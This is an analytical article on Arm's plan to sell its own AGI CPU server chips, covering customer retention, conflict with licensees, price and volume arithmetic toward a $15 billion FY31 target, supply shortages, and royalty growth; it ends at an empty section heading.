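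Arm has published much less about how its chip compares with other Arm-based ones. Thornton said only that it should be very competitive with Axion, Amazon's Graviton and Microsoft's Cobalt when those chips aren't running next to their owners' accelerators. Such comparisons are awkward for Arm because a chart showing the AGI CPU beating Vera or Graviton would be an advertisement against its own licensees.

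### Whether the buyers will stay

Charles Shi of Needham asked Haas how Arm would keep its largest customers. Shi said the industry had moved from buying standard chips to ordering custom ones, and then to designing them in-house. A hyperscaler that buys from Arm now might later design its own chips.

Haas answered that the market was big enough for both, and that Arm didn't need hyperscalers to stop making their own chips. That is a good reason to think Arm could find buyers, but Shi wanted to know whether it could keep them, and Haas didn't explain what would stop one from leaving.

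Thornton came closer to an explanation in Tokyo, where he said that these chips consist largely of Arm's technology, so another chip company has little opportunity to add anything of its own. A customer designing a replacement would face the same difficulty and would spend a lot of engineering effort on something quite similar to what it could already buy.

A large buyer could still save enough to justify licensing the compute subsystem and designing its own chip. Suppose a customer buys $2 billion of AGI CPUs a year and Arm's gross margin is 50%, so the chips cost about $1 billion to make. With a licence, the customer would pay that $1 billion plus a royalty of about $200 million to Arm, saving about $800 million a year before paying for its own engineers and licence fees. Arm's revenue from that customer would fall by 90%. A company buying $50 million of chips would save only about $20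 million, which is unlikely to pay for a server chip team. The customers Arm most needs to reach $15 billion therefore have the strongest reason to leave, and Meta already designs its own accelerators.

Contracts could keep such customers with Arm for a while, but Arm has disclosed very little about those contracts. Haas gave David Gibson no terms, and justified his confidence by saying that Child wouldn't have let him show numbers Child didn't trust. In Tokyo, Thornton declined to describe the agreements with Meta and OpenAI because they were confidential. He said Arm was "as confident as you can be in revenues that far out", which is a fairly weak assurance.

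Awad said some customers, including Meta, had committed to the first two generations of the chip, and Arm was still defining the third with its customers. Arm is counting on the third generation for a good deal of its FY31 revenue, but as of March nobody had agreed to buy it.

In November, Arm reported purchase orders from several customers extending into calendar 2027. Orders are firmer than expressions of interest, though Arm hasn't said on what terms customers can cancel or delay them. The orders also end more than two years before FY31 begins.

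Repeat business won't add much revenue by FY31 either. Haas and Awad both thought that customers would replace the chips after about five years, though Awad added that this was changing. On that schedule, chips that Arm delivers in early 2027 would be due for replacement in early 2032, after FY31 ends. Almost all of the $15 billion would therefore have to come from customers adding capacity or replacing other companies' chips.

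### Competing with its own licensees

Child told investors that the new business was "compounding, and not displacing, the IP business". Ross Seymore of Deutsche Bank then asked how Arm could be so sure that its chip sales wouldn't displace royalties, since a chip sold by Arm is one that Nvidia doesn't sell. Awad replied that companies design their own CPUs to get some advantage across a whole system, and that Arm was selling to those that want a more general chip. Haas added that neither the AGI CPU nor Vera had been on the market a month earlier, so a debate about conflict between them only showed how large the market was.

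Haas's answer avoids the question, since two products can compete even in a large market. But the direct loss would be small. If every AGI CPU replaced a chip of the same price built on Arm's compute subsystem, Arm would lose about $1.5 billion in royalties on $15 billion of sales and make about $7.5 billion in gross profit at a 50% margin. Many of the AGI CPUs would instead replace x86 chips, which earn Arm no royalties.

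A bigger danger is that licensees might stop relying on Arm. XPU.pub's *Arm Chips Are Back, and This Time They Mean Business* notes that people had long discussed the idea of Arm selling chips and had seen it as a problem for this reason. Licensees share their plans with Arm years before their products go on sale. Child cited that knowledge in March to defend his market forecast, and Arm could also use it to decide which chips to make and which customers to approach.

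Arm's executives say they have heard these worries before. When Arm introduced compute subsystems, investors asked whether it was competing with its customers and whether they would hate it. Haas told reporters at the AGI CPU launch that Arm now has customers for these subsystems in every market where investors had doubts (transcript, Arm, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because a chip company can use a compute subsystem to make its own product faster, but gains nothing when Arm sells a finished chip to a customer the company hoped to win.

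Haas also argued that Arm's chip could help the cloud companies. SAP might run its software on AGI CPUs in its own data center, then rent Arm-based servers from Amazon when it needs more capacity. That seems plausible for Amazon, which doesn't sell its chips, but the arrangement offers much less to Nvidia or Qualcomm.

Stephen Nellis of Reuters asked at the launch whether Arm's own chip designers would get new technology before its customers. Haas said they wouldn't, because long-term agreements commit Arm to delivery schedules and "nobody is going to get anything any earlier internally". Nellis also asked whether Arm would share what its designers learn from building the chip, but Haas didn't address that.

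Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which are among Arm's largest licensees, all made public comments supporting the launch. Ian King of Bloomberg asked why companies that make their own CPUs were endorsing a product that overlapped with them. Awad said Arm could now offer each customer a design, a subsystem or a finished chip, and would be content if many never bought the chip.

Licensees have kept signing contracts too. 金融界's *Arm赚翻了，却要“砸”客户的饭碗* (2026) reports that Arm sold four more compute subsystem licences in the September quarter, for data centers and smartphones. The annual value of its licence contracts rose 12% from a year earlier. These contracts are mildly reassuring, but a licensee that decided to leave would need years to design a replacement and would keep paying Arm in the meantime.

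Qualcomm has been openly hostile to Arm in a dispute that began before the AGI CPU. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that Qualcomm had complained to competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and South Korea, accusing Arm of restricting access to its technology. Arm denied the accusation. Qualcomm has a stronger reason to press its complaint now that the two companies are also going to sell rival server chips, which makes equal access more important.

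## The arithmetic of prices, volumes and yearly growth

The number of chips Arm has to sell to reach $15 billion depends on their average price. Arm has given a rough idea of today's price and expects later chips to cost more, but it won't disclose how many it plans to sell.

### What Arm has revealed about the price

At the investor session on 24 March, Mehdi Hosseini of Susquehanna asked what chip prices Arm was assuming. Arm answered that prices would vary by customer and volume, that comparable x86 chips cost "just shy of $2,000", and that the AGI CPU's price was probably not too far from that. The transcript lists Drew Henry, who runs Arm's robotics and car business, as the speaker, though Hosseini had asked Child.

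The transcript is garbled where the speaker discusses later generations. It has prices rising by $50, maybe $75, or maybe even doubling, depending on the number of cores. The speaker probably meant 50% and 75%, since $50 is only 2.5% of the price of a $2,000 chip, which is very far from doubling. Later chips would then cost $3,000 to $4,000. It is also unclear whether the price would rise once or with each generation. If it rose 50% twice, the third chip would cost $4,500.

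Child's prepared talk fits the larger increases better. He said Arm expects higher volumes and more complex chips to raise the average price "significantly by FY31". Complexity is a good reason to charge more, but higher volumes usually bring discounts. If Arm reaches its target through a few very large customers, they will probably pay less per chip, and Arm will have to sell more chips.

In Tokyo, an analyst tried to work out the number of chips by assuming that each would have 200 to 300 cores by FY31. Thornton wouldn't help, saying that Arm keeps both prices and volumes secret, as most chip companies do, mainly because the price of each chip depends so much on volume (Arm, 2026).

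Costs could also push prices up. In July, Arm told analysts it was still working out how recent supply-chain price increases should affect its own pricing. Passing those increases on would help Arm reach $15 billion in revenue without making the business any more profitable.

### From dollars to chips and gigawatts

To bring in $15 billion in FY31, Arm would have to sell 7.5 million chips at $2,000 each, or 3.75 million at $4,000. Bringing in $1 billion in FY28 would take about 500,000 chips at $2,000.

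At $2,000 a chip, Arm would have to sell 7.5 million chips in FY31, which at 136 cores each would contain about a billion cores. Arm reported in July that 1.5 billion of its Neoverse cores had shipped in total, 500 million of them in the previous nine months. Arm's own chips would therefore need about one and a half times as many cores as all its Neoverse licensees together were shipping in a year.

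If a one-gigawatt data center needs 120 million cores, as Haas claims, it needs about 880,000 of the 136-core chips, which would cost about $1.8 billion at $2,000 each. Arm's target is equivalent to supplying every CPU for about 8.5 gigawatts of new data centers in a single year. The $1 billion for FY28 is equivalent to supplying the CPUs for a little over half a gigawatt.

Later chips will have more cores and higher prices, so the table tries several combinations. It keeps 120 million cores per gigawatt throughout.

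| Cores per chip | Price per chip | Price per core | Chips for $15 billion | Chips per gigawatt | Gigawatts for $15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | $2,000 | $15 | 7.5 million | 880,000 | 8.5 |
| 136 | $4,000 | $29 | 3.75 million | 880,000 | 4.3 |
| 200 | $3,000 | $15 | 5 million | 600,000 | 8.3 |
| 272 | $3,000 | $11 | 5 million | 440,000 | 11.3 |
| 272 | $4,000 | $15 | 3.75 million | 440,000 | 8.5 |

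The number of gigawatts depends only on the price per core. If Arm doubles both the cores and the price of each chip, it needs to sell half as many chips for the same revenue, but it still has to equip just as many data centers. Something like this may well happen, since Child said that the number of Arm cores in its customers' data center chips was rising by about 20% a year. At that rate, a 136-core chip in 2026 would be followed by one with about 280 cores in 2030. At $4,000, that chip would cost twice the price indicated today, but no more per core.

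The number of cores a site needs per gigawatt matters just as much. If it stays at today's 30 million and a 136-core chip sells for $2,000, Arm would have to supply every CPU for 34 gigawatts of capacity in a year to meet its revenue target.

The Next Platform cites estimates of 100 to 150 gigawatts of extra AI capacity, which would come to 20 to 30 gigawatts a year if companies built evenly over five years. To reach even 8.5 gigawatts a year, Arm would have to supply 28% to 43% of the CPUs for those sites, two or three times the 15% share that its market forecast implies. To earn $15 billion from 15% of the cores, Arm would need to charge about $28 to $42 per core.

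The real gap is probably smaller, because Arm can also sell chips for ordinary servers and companies may build more in FY31 than in an average year. But Arm's 15% is a share of revenue. At $2,000 a chip, Arm would charge less per core than its rivals, so it would have to supply more than 15% of the cores to earn 15% of the revenue.

### Whether Arm could charge more

The $2,000 figure is low compared with published prices. AMD's list price for its 192-core chip is about $62 a core. At that rate, a 136-core chip would cost around $8,400, and Arm could reach $15 billion by selling 1.8 million of them, enough for about two gigawatts. But Arm is selling mainly to large customers, who pay less than list price.

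Haas said at the launch that efficient CPUs could save up to $10 billion in building a one-gigawatt data center, which supports a higher price. When an investor asked how he got that figure, Haas gave only part of the formula, saying that the site costs roughly $50 billion and that Arm's chips use about half as much power as x86 chips. Earlier figures for 120 million cores roughly reproduce his answer. Arm's chips would draw about 265 megawatts and Intel's about 470, and the 205 megawatts saved would be worth about $10 billion at $50 billion per gigawatt.

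That saving is more than $11,000 for each of the 880,000 chips. A customer that can't get more power could therefore pay several times $2,000 for an AGI CPU and still save money compared with buying x86 chips. At $1.8 billion, the CPUs would also be less than 4% of the $50 billion total.

But the saving is an upper limit on what a customer should be willing to pay, and how much of it Arm can keep depends on competition. Nvidia also claims twice the energy efficiency of x86 for Vera, so a buyer can get much of the same saving there. Haas values each megawatt saved at the average cost of building one, which is reasonable only if the customer has other equipment ready to use that power.

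### The path from $1 billion to $15 billion

Andrew Gardiner of Citi asked what gave Arm confidence in its path to $15 billion. Child answered that chip revenue would be about $1 billion in FY28, roughly double the next year, double again the year after, and then perhaps slightly more than double. Taken literally, this gives $2 billion in FY29, $4 billion in FY30 and a little over $8 billion in FY31, which is only slightly more than half of the target he had just presented.

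The table compares his description with three paths that do reach $15 billion.

| Path, in billions of dollars | FY28 | FY29 | FY30 | FY31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's description, taken literally | 1 | 2 | 4 | a little over 8 |
| Steady growth from $1 billion | 1 | 2.5 | 6.1 | 15 |
| Doubling in FY29, then steady growth | 1 | 2 | 5.5 | 15 |
| Steady growth from $2 billion | 2 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 15 |

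Arm would have to multiply its chip revenue by about 2.5 every year for three years if it started from $1 billion, or by slightly less than 2 if it started from $2 billion.

Child was answering a question on stage, so he may have been imprecise. Or he may have been thinking of the number of chips. If the number Arm sold doubled each year for three years, and the average price also doubled over the period, $1 billion would grow to $16 billion. That is close to the target, but this explanation doesn't quite fit his words. Gardiner had asked about revenue, and Child gave higher prices as one of the reasons for the growth, along with more customers and an easing of the memory shortage.

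The bars on Arm's slide for Tokyo don't settle the matter, because only the FY31 bar has a figure. On a chart drawn to scale, steady growth would make the FY30 bar 41% as tall as the FY31 bar if revenue started at $1 billion, or 51% if it started at $2 billion. The slide does rule out Child's doublings, taken literally, as the official forecast, because they would end at about $8 billion. It also describes the growth as exponential, which strictly means the same multiple every year, but people often use the word for any steep rise.

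Child's talk gives a further clue to chip revenue in FY29. He said that Arm's cloud revenue, including chips, would overtake its revenue from phones and other edge devices in FY30, so it would still be smaller in FY29. Arm forecast that royalties would grow 20% a year, which would bring them to about $4.5 billion in FY29. If a quarter of those royalties came from the cloud, the other royalties would be about $3.4 billion, and chip revenue would have to be below $2.3 billion for cloud revenue to remain smaller. A larger cloud share would lower that limit. This assumes that Child was comparing only royalties and chip sales, as Arm's slides do.

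The first doubling therefore looks like part of the March plan. Oninvest's *Arm's AI chip demand data overshadowed quarterly report* likewise reports that Arm had expected $2 billion of CPU sales by 2029. To reach $15 billion two years later, sales would have to multiply by about 2.7 each year. At that rate, Arm would have to add $9.5 billion of chip revenue in FY31 alone, almost twice the whole company's revenue in FY26.

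Arm would now need slower growth to reach its target because it hopes to start from higher revenue. In November, Arm said it was more confident of earning up to $2 billion from the chip over FY27 and FY28 combined, according to 凤凰网. If $1.8 billion of that came in FY28, doubling every year would take Arm almost to $15 billion. Child's description of the growth would then be about right, though his starting figure would have been too low.

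Arm hasn't raised its target despite the better start. Arm's *SoftBank Investor Briefing* repeated the $15 billion figure, still using internal estimates from March, and the financial data company Quartr gives the same figure in its summary of Arm's November material. Applying the original 2.5-fold yearly growth to $2 billion would have given $30 billion. Arm is in effect forecasting slower growth from a larger base, which is easier to believe.

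In July, Child said that Arm would report chip revenue on a separate line once it reached 10% of the total, which he expected in FY28, so investors will be able to check early progress directly. FY29 will be more informative about the target. If chip revenue is only $2 billion that year, Arm will need to multiply it by 7.5 in two years, compared with about four if it is close to $4 billion.

### Three generations of chips

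Thornton attributed the steep rise towards FY31 partly to having three generations on sale at once, and partly to growing demand from AI agents. With all three on sale, the average price will be lower than the price of the newest chip. If Arm sold equal numbers at $2,000, $3,000 and $4,000, the average would be $3,000, and Arm would need to sell 5 million chips to make $15 billion in revenue. To raise the average to $4,000, it would have to sell mostly third-generation chips or charge more for them.

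The timing of the third chip is tight. Arm's roadmap has customers getting samples of the second chip in 2027 and of the third at an unspecified later date. Volume production comes after that. For the first chip, Arm expects about a year between samples and commercial deliveries.

If the other chips take just as long to go from samples to deliveries, and the third follows the second by 12 to 18 months, as Cherney reported Arm plans, Arm would begin delivering the third chip between early 2029 and mid-2030. FY31 starts in April 2030, so Arm could have more than a year to build up sales beforehand, or it could begin deliveries after FY31 had started.

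As of March, no customer had committed to the third chip, which is normal for a product several years away. Arm therefore set the $15 billion target before it had settled what one of the three chips would be, so the price and core count it assumed for that chip must have been estimates.

### What a delay would cost

Forecast revenue grows so fast that a small delay would greatly reduce a given year's total. The table shows FY31 chip revenue if every year's sales came late by the same amount, assuming steady growth between years.

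| Delay | FY31 revenue, starting from $1 billion in FY28 | FY31 revenue, starting from $2 billion in FY28 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Three months | $12.0 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Six months | $9.6 billion | $10.7 billion |
| One year | $6.1 billion | $7.7 billion |

A one-year delay would cut FY31 revenue by roughly half or more, even if Arm eventually sold every chip it had planned to. Arm would reach $15 billion in FY32 instead. That might be a modest setback for the company, but a very large miss for anyone who had valued the shares on FY31 profit.

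A delay to the third chip alone would reduce revenue less, because Arm could keep selling the other two. Suppose Arm expected the third chip to bring in half of the $15 billion, with sales of about 1.9 million chips at $4,000 each. If every customer bought a second-generation chip at $3,000 instead, Arm's total would fall to about $13.1 billion. It would fall to about $10.3 billion if half of those orders went to rivals or waited for the new chip, and to $7.5 billion if all of them did.

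Customers might need more second-generation chips to get the same number of cores, which would reduce the loss. How many would accept the older chip depends on what AMD and Nvidia are selling by then and how badly customers need CPUs. In a shortage like that of 2026, most would probably buy it.

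## Orders, supply and progress since March 2026

By early December 2026, Arm had not reported any revenue from production AGI CPUs. It had reported more than $2 billion of demand for FY27 and FY28 combined, purchase orders from several customers, and enough manufacturing capacity to deliver at least $1 billion of chips. The first commercial deliveries are due between January and March 2027.

### Demand, orders and revenue

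Some of Arm's figures for demand, orders and revenue are much firmer than others, though news reports have often treated them as the same thing. A company that asks how soon it could get chips has only shown interest. Arm uses "demand" to mean an estimate of what customers want to buy, and this estimate is based largely on forecasts that customers can change at no cost. A purchase order is a formal request for a stated quantity, and its cancellation terms determine how binding it is. Secured supply is capacity that manufacturers have agreed to provide. Investors can use it to judge how much Arm could deliver, but not who will buy it. Arm records revenue last, when it delivers the chips.

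Child's March "line of sight" to more than $1 billion was forecast demand. The figure of more than $2 billion that Arm gave on its May earnings call was also forecast demand, though some of it may have been closer to interest. Andrew Gardiner of Citi asked where the increase had come from in only six weeks. Haas said that some launch customers had raised their forecasts, and that others, which Arm hadn't named in March, had said they were ready to deploy the chip and asked how quickly they could get units. In StatementDog's transcript, he adds that customers can order finished racks from Supermicro, Lenovo and ASRock, and that many already have software that runs on Arm. This makes such a fast increase easier to believe.

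Several reports overstated how firm this demand was. Mujtaba's *Arm Doubles AGI CPU Revenue Forecast to $2 Billion by 2028* presented it as a new revenue estimate, although Child had kept the revenue outlook at $1 billion on the same call. Quartz (2026) described the first $1 billion as orders when Arm was still calling it demand. Translations can also be wrong by a factor of ten, because Chinese uses units of 100 million for large sums. StatementDog's Chinese summary of the May call puts the data center CPU market at $10 billion to $12 billion, a tenth of the figures Haas discussed.

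### The record from March to November

Arm's main updates in 2026 all concern the same two fiscal years, FY27 and FY28.

| Date | Demand or orders | Secured supply | Chip revenue outlook for the two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | More than $1 billion of demand | Enough for $1 billion | About $1 billion |
| 6 May | More than $2 billion of demand | Enough for $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 29 July | More than $2 billion of demand | Enough for $1 billion, with progress on more | $1 billion, with more confidence of exceeding it |
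| 4 November | Purchase orders from several customers | Still expanding | More confidence in up to $2 billion |

In March, Arm told investors that it had secured its supply. Six weeks later, it said that a lack of supply was keeping it from raising its forecast. These statements are compatible because, as Haas explained in May, the supply in place in March was for $1 billion of chips. Demand had since doubled without a matching increase in supply. Investors who took the March statement to mean that supply was no longer a risk would therefore have been wrong by the next update.

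Child also roughly split the $1 billion between FY27 and FY28. The transcript is garbled both times, but the readable figures are about $90 million and $910 million, which add up to the total. The smaller figure must be for January to March 2027, the only quarter of FY27 with production sales, and the larger one for FY28. At about $2,000 a chip, Arm would sell 45,000 chips in that quarter, enough to fill 750 of its standard air-cooled racks, and an average of about 114,000 a quarter in FY28.

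Around 1 June, Haas said that Arm might reach the $15 billion early. To get there one year early, Arm would have to multiply its chip sales by 2.8 in each of the two years after FY28, starting from $1.9 billion, instead of roughly doubling them each year for three years. Child expects supply to be only starting to loosen during that time.

When Gary Mobley of StoneX asked about demand in FY29 to FY31 on the July call, Haas said that Arm was "not changing the numbers at all". He said the March outlook was based on Arm's view of supply at the time, and that supply had clearly become an issue since then. Child said Arm had higher internal targets, but that until its suppliers had more capacity, he was mostly concerned with getting to $2 billion in FY28.

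*Arm CEO* (Holloway, 2026) reported that Haas made a similar point in September, telling CNBC that supply, not demand, was limiting growth in chip revenue.

The November update was the biggest advance since the launch because Arm could now point to purchase orders. Quartr's *Arm (ARM) investor relations material* describes demand as converting to orders. 羅 (2026), in *〈財報〉Arm營收年增27%仍難振信心 權利金收入失色、盤後一度跌3.5%*, reports that Arm attributed its greater confidence to supply added in the previous 90 days and to its customer mix.

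In July, Child said Arm was "optimizing our customer mix and commercial terms". Because Arm has too few chips, it could favor customers that pay more per chip or accept stricter contracts. Some of the increase from $1 billion towards $2 billion may therefore come from higher prices, which would mean that the number of chips was growing more slowly than revenue.

The November statement is still weaker than it looks, because "up to $2 billion" sets a maximum but no minimum, and Arm has not published the value of the orders. It is also unclear how much of FY28 they cover. 凤凰网 says they extend into calendar 2027, while AlphaSense's *ARM Holdings PLC Earnings*, a summary of the November call, says they extend through it. The orders would cover three of FY28's four quarters if they run to December 2027, but hardly any of the year if they end in early 2027.

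Arm's published demand figure also stopped rising after May. Demand had supposedly doubled in six weeks, but the figure was still "more than $2 billion" in July, even though Haas said demand had become stronger. Arm may see no point in advertising demand it can't meet. But customers in a shortage also have a reason to ask several chipmakers for more than they need, hoping that one will deliver, so the same planned data center could appear in the demand figures of Arm, AMD and Intel. Purchase orders reduce this problem if canceling them is expensive.

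### How a chip reaches a customer

An AGI CPU starts as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon on which TSMC makes many copies of a circuit at once. Each chip contains two pieces of silicon, so the 500,000 chips that would bring in about $1 billion require a million working pieces. Packaging joins the two pieces on a substrate, a small board that connects them to the rest of the server. Test machines then check the finished chip, and a server maker installs it alongside memory and builds the rack.

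Arm can sell only as many chips as the most limited of these steps allows. If it had enough wafers for $2 billion worth of chips but enough substrates for only $1.2 billion worth, it could deliver $1.2 billion worth. Memory isn't part of the chip, but Haas includes it in Arm's supply because a customer can't use a server CPU without it.

In July, Haas said that supplies of memory, test equipment, substrates and wafers were very tight, and that many companies were struggling to secure even $50 million of extra supply. He also said that CPU makers with their own factories, a group that must include Intel, had been unable to meet demand. Arm's executives haven't said which shortage limits the AGI CPU most, though Child singled out wafers and memory in May.

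Timm Schulze-Melander of Rothschild & Co Redburn asked whether Arm could have 99% of what it needed and still be held up by one small missing component. Haas said this wasn't a concern, because Arm knew its partners' capabilities well and had no single point of failure. His answer is reassuring about a last-minute surprise, but every chip still has to go through all of the steps, several of which were short of capacity.

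Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked on the same call why Arm couldn't find supply for just $1 billion more in a $50 billion market, when several manufacturers could make the chip. Haas answered only that the market was very tight. Switching manufacturers would be difficult because Arm designed the chip for TSMC's 3-nanometer process, and moving it would require a lot of redesign, probably too much to help in FY28. Another $1 billion of sales would also require about $600 million of manufacturing, at the gross margin of roughly 40% that Arm hopes for from the first chip.

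Arm is a new customer for much of this capacity as well. AlphaSense reports that Arm acknowledged AMD's longer history, wider range of products, capacity purchases and established relationships with suppliers. A wide range helps in a shortage because AMD can move some of its capacity to whichever chips are selling best. Arm has only one server chip to make, and suppliers have no record of past orders against which to judge its forecasts.

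Almost all of the detail about Arm's own shortages comes from Arm, and a lack of supply is a flattering reason for not raising a forecast. There is good reason to believe Arm, though, because AMD was also working to increase supply to meet demand in May. High memory prices have also reduced smartphone sales, which lowers Arm's royalties, and Arm is unlikely to invent a problem that makes its main business look worse. Futurum Research's *Arm Q1 FY 2027* (2026) also treats supply as a limit on the chip business, along with Arm's ability to execute its plans.

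Child expects supply to remain tight through FY28 and to expand substantially in FY29 and FY30. He cited estimates that wafer capacity would grow by 70% to 100%, and memory capacity by even more. But Arm needs much faster growth than its suppliers are planning. If the price per core stays about the same, going from $1.9 billion in FY28 to $15 billion in FY31 will require almost eight times as many cores.

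Newer manufacturing processes fit more cores on each wafer, so Arm won't need eight times as many wafers. It will still need a much larger share of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity than it has now, while AMD, Nvidia and the cloud companies try to expand too. Arm may have to commit money to suppliers well before it knows how many chips its customers will take in FY31. If it waits for firm orders, its competitors could buy the capacity first.

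### Deliveries so far

In July, Haas said that Arm had delivered initial product to multiple customers. On the same call, Child described shipping as starting at the end of the year, so he evidently didn't count these chips as commercial shipments. They were most likely meant for testing and preparing customers' software.

Reports differ slightly on when commercial shipments will start. Wang (2026), in *Arm readies AGI CPU shipments, eyes 3Q stream in fiscal 2028*, reported that they would start at the end of calendar 2026. In its November results, Arm put the first commercial deliveries in the fourth quarter of FY27, which begins on 1 January 2027. Any shipments before then would not be significant, according to AlphaSense's summary, which explains most of the difference.

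Arm has kept to its schedule so far, since in November it gave the same quarter that Child had given in May. That is encouraging for a company making its first production chip, but Arm hasn't yet had to deliver tens of thousands of working chips in a quarter.

The sales figure for that first quarter won't be very informative, because if deliveries come a few weeks late, some of the $90 million will move from March into April, and so from FY27 into FY28, without changing the two-year total. Arm's next results, due on 3 February 2027, should be more useful, as Child has promised to give a much firmer estimate for the March quarter then and some indication of what to expect in FY28. Investors will also see whether Arm raises its $1 billion outlook or continues to express confidence in "up to" $2 billion.

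### A separate line for chip revenue

Arm reports two kinds of revenue, royalties and "license and other", and plans to add chip sales as a third line once they reach 10% of the total. The first quarter of chip sales is unlikely to qualify, since $90 million would be about 5% of Arm's revenue.

The 10% threshold is a modest test of progress. Arm is on course for about $6 billion of revenue in FY27. If its IP business then grows to about $7 billion in FY28, chip sales will have to reach roughly $780 million that year to make up 10% of total revenue. The original plan of $910 million would be just above that threshold, while $1.9 billion would be a little over a fifth of the total. If the new line hasn't appeared by the end of FY28, Arm will probably have missed even its March outlook.

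Once the line exists, outsiders can compare actual sales with what Arm's executives have said about demand. They can also follow licences and royalties without chip sales mixed in, and look for signs that the chip business is driving licensees away. They should also be able to estimate the chip's gross margin. Arm's cost of sales in the September quarter was about $42 million, because designs cost very little to deliver. Chip sales of $225 million at a 40% margin would add $135 million to that cost, so nearly all of a large increase would come from chips.

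The new revenue line won't show how many chips Arm sold, at what price or to whom. If chip revenue rises by half in a year, outsiders won't know whether Arm sold more chips or charged more for each. They also may not know whether the chips are in use, because if Arm sells to server makers, it can record the revenue while the chips sit unused for lack of memory.

### What $2 billion would show about $15 billion

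Chip revenue of $2 billion by the end of FY28 would remove some of the doubts about Arm's forecast. It would show that Arm can get a server chip made in large numbers and that customers will pay for it, neither of which Arm had shown by December 2026.

Sales of $1.9 billion in FY28 would still give Arm a small share of the market, about 4.5% of the $42 billion that Arm's growth rate implies for 2027, or about 3.5% of the $54 billion that AMD's plans suggest. Arm would then have to more than triple its share by FY31 if the market grew as Arm assumed, or double it if the market reached AMD's $220 billion.

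The main problem with using early sales as evidence is that Arm will make them during a shortage. A customer that would rather stay with x86 may buy AGI CPUs because it can't get enough chips from AMD or Intel. Child expects supply to expand before Arm's target year, so buyers will probably have more choice by then. Strong sales in FY28 can't show how many of them will still choose Arm.

SiliconANGLE's *Arm’s stock sinks even as it reveals strong interest in its CPUs* (2026) describes the $2 billion as demand for Arm's first CPU, while the FY31 forecast relies heavily on the third. A customer that is happy with the first chip is more likely to buy later ones, but it will also compare those later chips with whatever AMD and Nvidia are selling at the time.

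Disappointing FY28 revenue would also be hard to interpret. If Arm sold only $1.2 billion of chips because it couldn't get enough substrates, customers might still want the rest a year later, and Arm could meet its target late. If Arm had the chips but customers canceled their orders, the problem would be far more serious. To distinguish these cases, investors would need to know whether Arm had unsold chips or unfilled orders.

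Sales in FY29 should be better evidence of which CPUs customers prefer. If supply loosens as Child expects, customers will be able to buy other CPUs without a long wait, so Arm will have to win orders on price and performance.

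## The other $10 billion and the profit target

Arm expects revenue from its IP business to grow from $4.92 billion in FY26 to about $10 billion in FY31, or about 15% a year. Arm estimates that this business would contribute about two thirds of the company's FY31 profit target of more than $9 a share, even though chips would bring in more revenue.

### How the IP business is meant to double

Child told Arm's investors on 24 March that he expected royalties to grow by an average of 20% a year for five years. That would take them from $2.61 billion to about $6.5 billion. Licences and other fees would have to bring in the remaining $3.5 billion of the $10 billion, up from $2.31 billion. They would need to grow by only about 9% a year to do that, and licence revenue has recently grown more than twice as fast.

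The royalty forecast is harder to meet. Royalties grew about 14% a year over the past five years and more than 20% a year over the last two, so Child is assuming that the recent pace will continue for another five years. At 14% a year, royalties would reach only $5.0 billion, and the IP business would fall about $1.5 billion short of its target.

Arm's royalties depend on how many chips its customers sell, the price of those chips and the percentage Arm receives. Arm roughly doubled that percentage when customers moved from the older Armv8 architecture to Armv9, and doubled it again for compute subsystems. But each customer can make those moves only once. Child described the increases from one generation of Armv9 to the next as slight, and Haas said in July that the vast majority of smartphone customers were already on Armv9. Any further large increase in the royalty rate for phones will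 have to come mainly from compute subsystems.

### What the contracts guarantee

Child's main evidence for the forecast is that existing contracts set the rates for 70% of the royalties Arm expects from FY27 to FY31. For FY31 alone, the share is about 60%. If royalties reach $6.5 billion that year, about $3.9 billion would come at agreed rates and $2.6 billion at rates Arm still has to negotiate, almost all with existing customers.

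Contracts set the rates for 95% of expected royalties from cars and robots and 85% of those from the cloud. The share is only 65% for phones and other consumer devices, whose makers redesign their products more often.

A contracted rate doesn't guarantee any sales. If a customer agrees to pay 5% and sells $500 million of chips instead of $1 billion, Arm receives $25 million instead of $50 million, and the customer hasn't broken the contract. The contracts protect Arm against customers bargaining the rate down, which is a real risk over five years, but not against a weak phone market. The 70% is also a share of Arm's own forecast, so it can't show whether the forecast is too high.

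Shipping more chips isn't always enough either. According to 凤凰网, Arm's partners reported shipping more than 10 billion chips in the September 2026 quarter, 1.5 billion, or almost 18%, more than a year earlier. Royalties rose only 8%, so Arm's average royalty fell from roughly 7.3 cents a chip to 6.7 cents. Arm earns far more from an expensive phone or server chip than from a cheap controller, and phones sold badly.

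### Royalties and licences in 2026

Royalty growth has been uneven. Arm (2026) reported growth of 27% for the December 2025 quarter, and growth was 22% in the June 2026 quarter. Growth then slowed sharply in the September quarter, while licence revenue jumped. The table compares that quarter with the September 2025 quarter. The 2025 royalty figure is from Arm (2025), and the 2025 licence figure is from Converge Digest's *Arm Reports 34% Revenue Growth as AI Era Drives Demand* (2025).

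| | September 2025 quarter | September 2026 quarter | Growth | Growth Arm forecast in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royalties | $620 million | $670 million | 8% | low teens |
| Licence and other | $515 million | $773 million | 50% | about 30% |
| Total | $1,135 million | $1,443 million | 27% | about 22% |

Royalties therefore missed a forecast Arm had made three months earlier. Analysts had expected more, about $721 million, according to 羅. Arm said royalties fell short because high memory prices had hurt phone sales.

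In July, Child had told analysts that extra licence revenue would at least make up for any weakness in royalties, and in September it easily did. But as Hsiao (2026) points out in *Arm's quarterly revenue rises 27% as licensing outpaces smartphone-weighed royalties*, most of the growth therefore came from licensing deals and not from Arm's recurring income. Licences accounted for about 84% of the increase. Arm attributed the jump partly to the timing and size of several large agreements, so it is a poor guide to future quarters. The annual value of Arm's licence contracts is a steadier measure. It rose 12%, to $1.79 billion, which is still faster than the 9% a year that the FY31 forecast requires.

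Data center royalties doubled in the same quarter. Dolphin Research's *ARM (Trans)* (2026), a set of notes on Arm's February earnings call, puts data centers at 15% to 20% of revenue and smartphones at 40% to 45%. If data centers provided 10% to 15% of royalties in September 2025, doubling would have added $62 million to $93 million. But total royalties rose by only $50 million, so royalties from everything else would have fallen by about 2% to 8%. Royalties from cars and robots rose 50%, so those from consumer devices would have fallen by more. This is hard to reconcile with Haas's July comment that Arm was projecting double-digit growth in smartphone royalties despite a shrinking market.

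### The royalty growth Arm now needs

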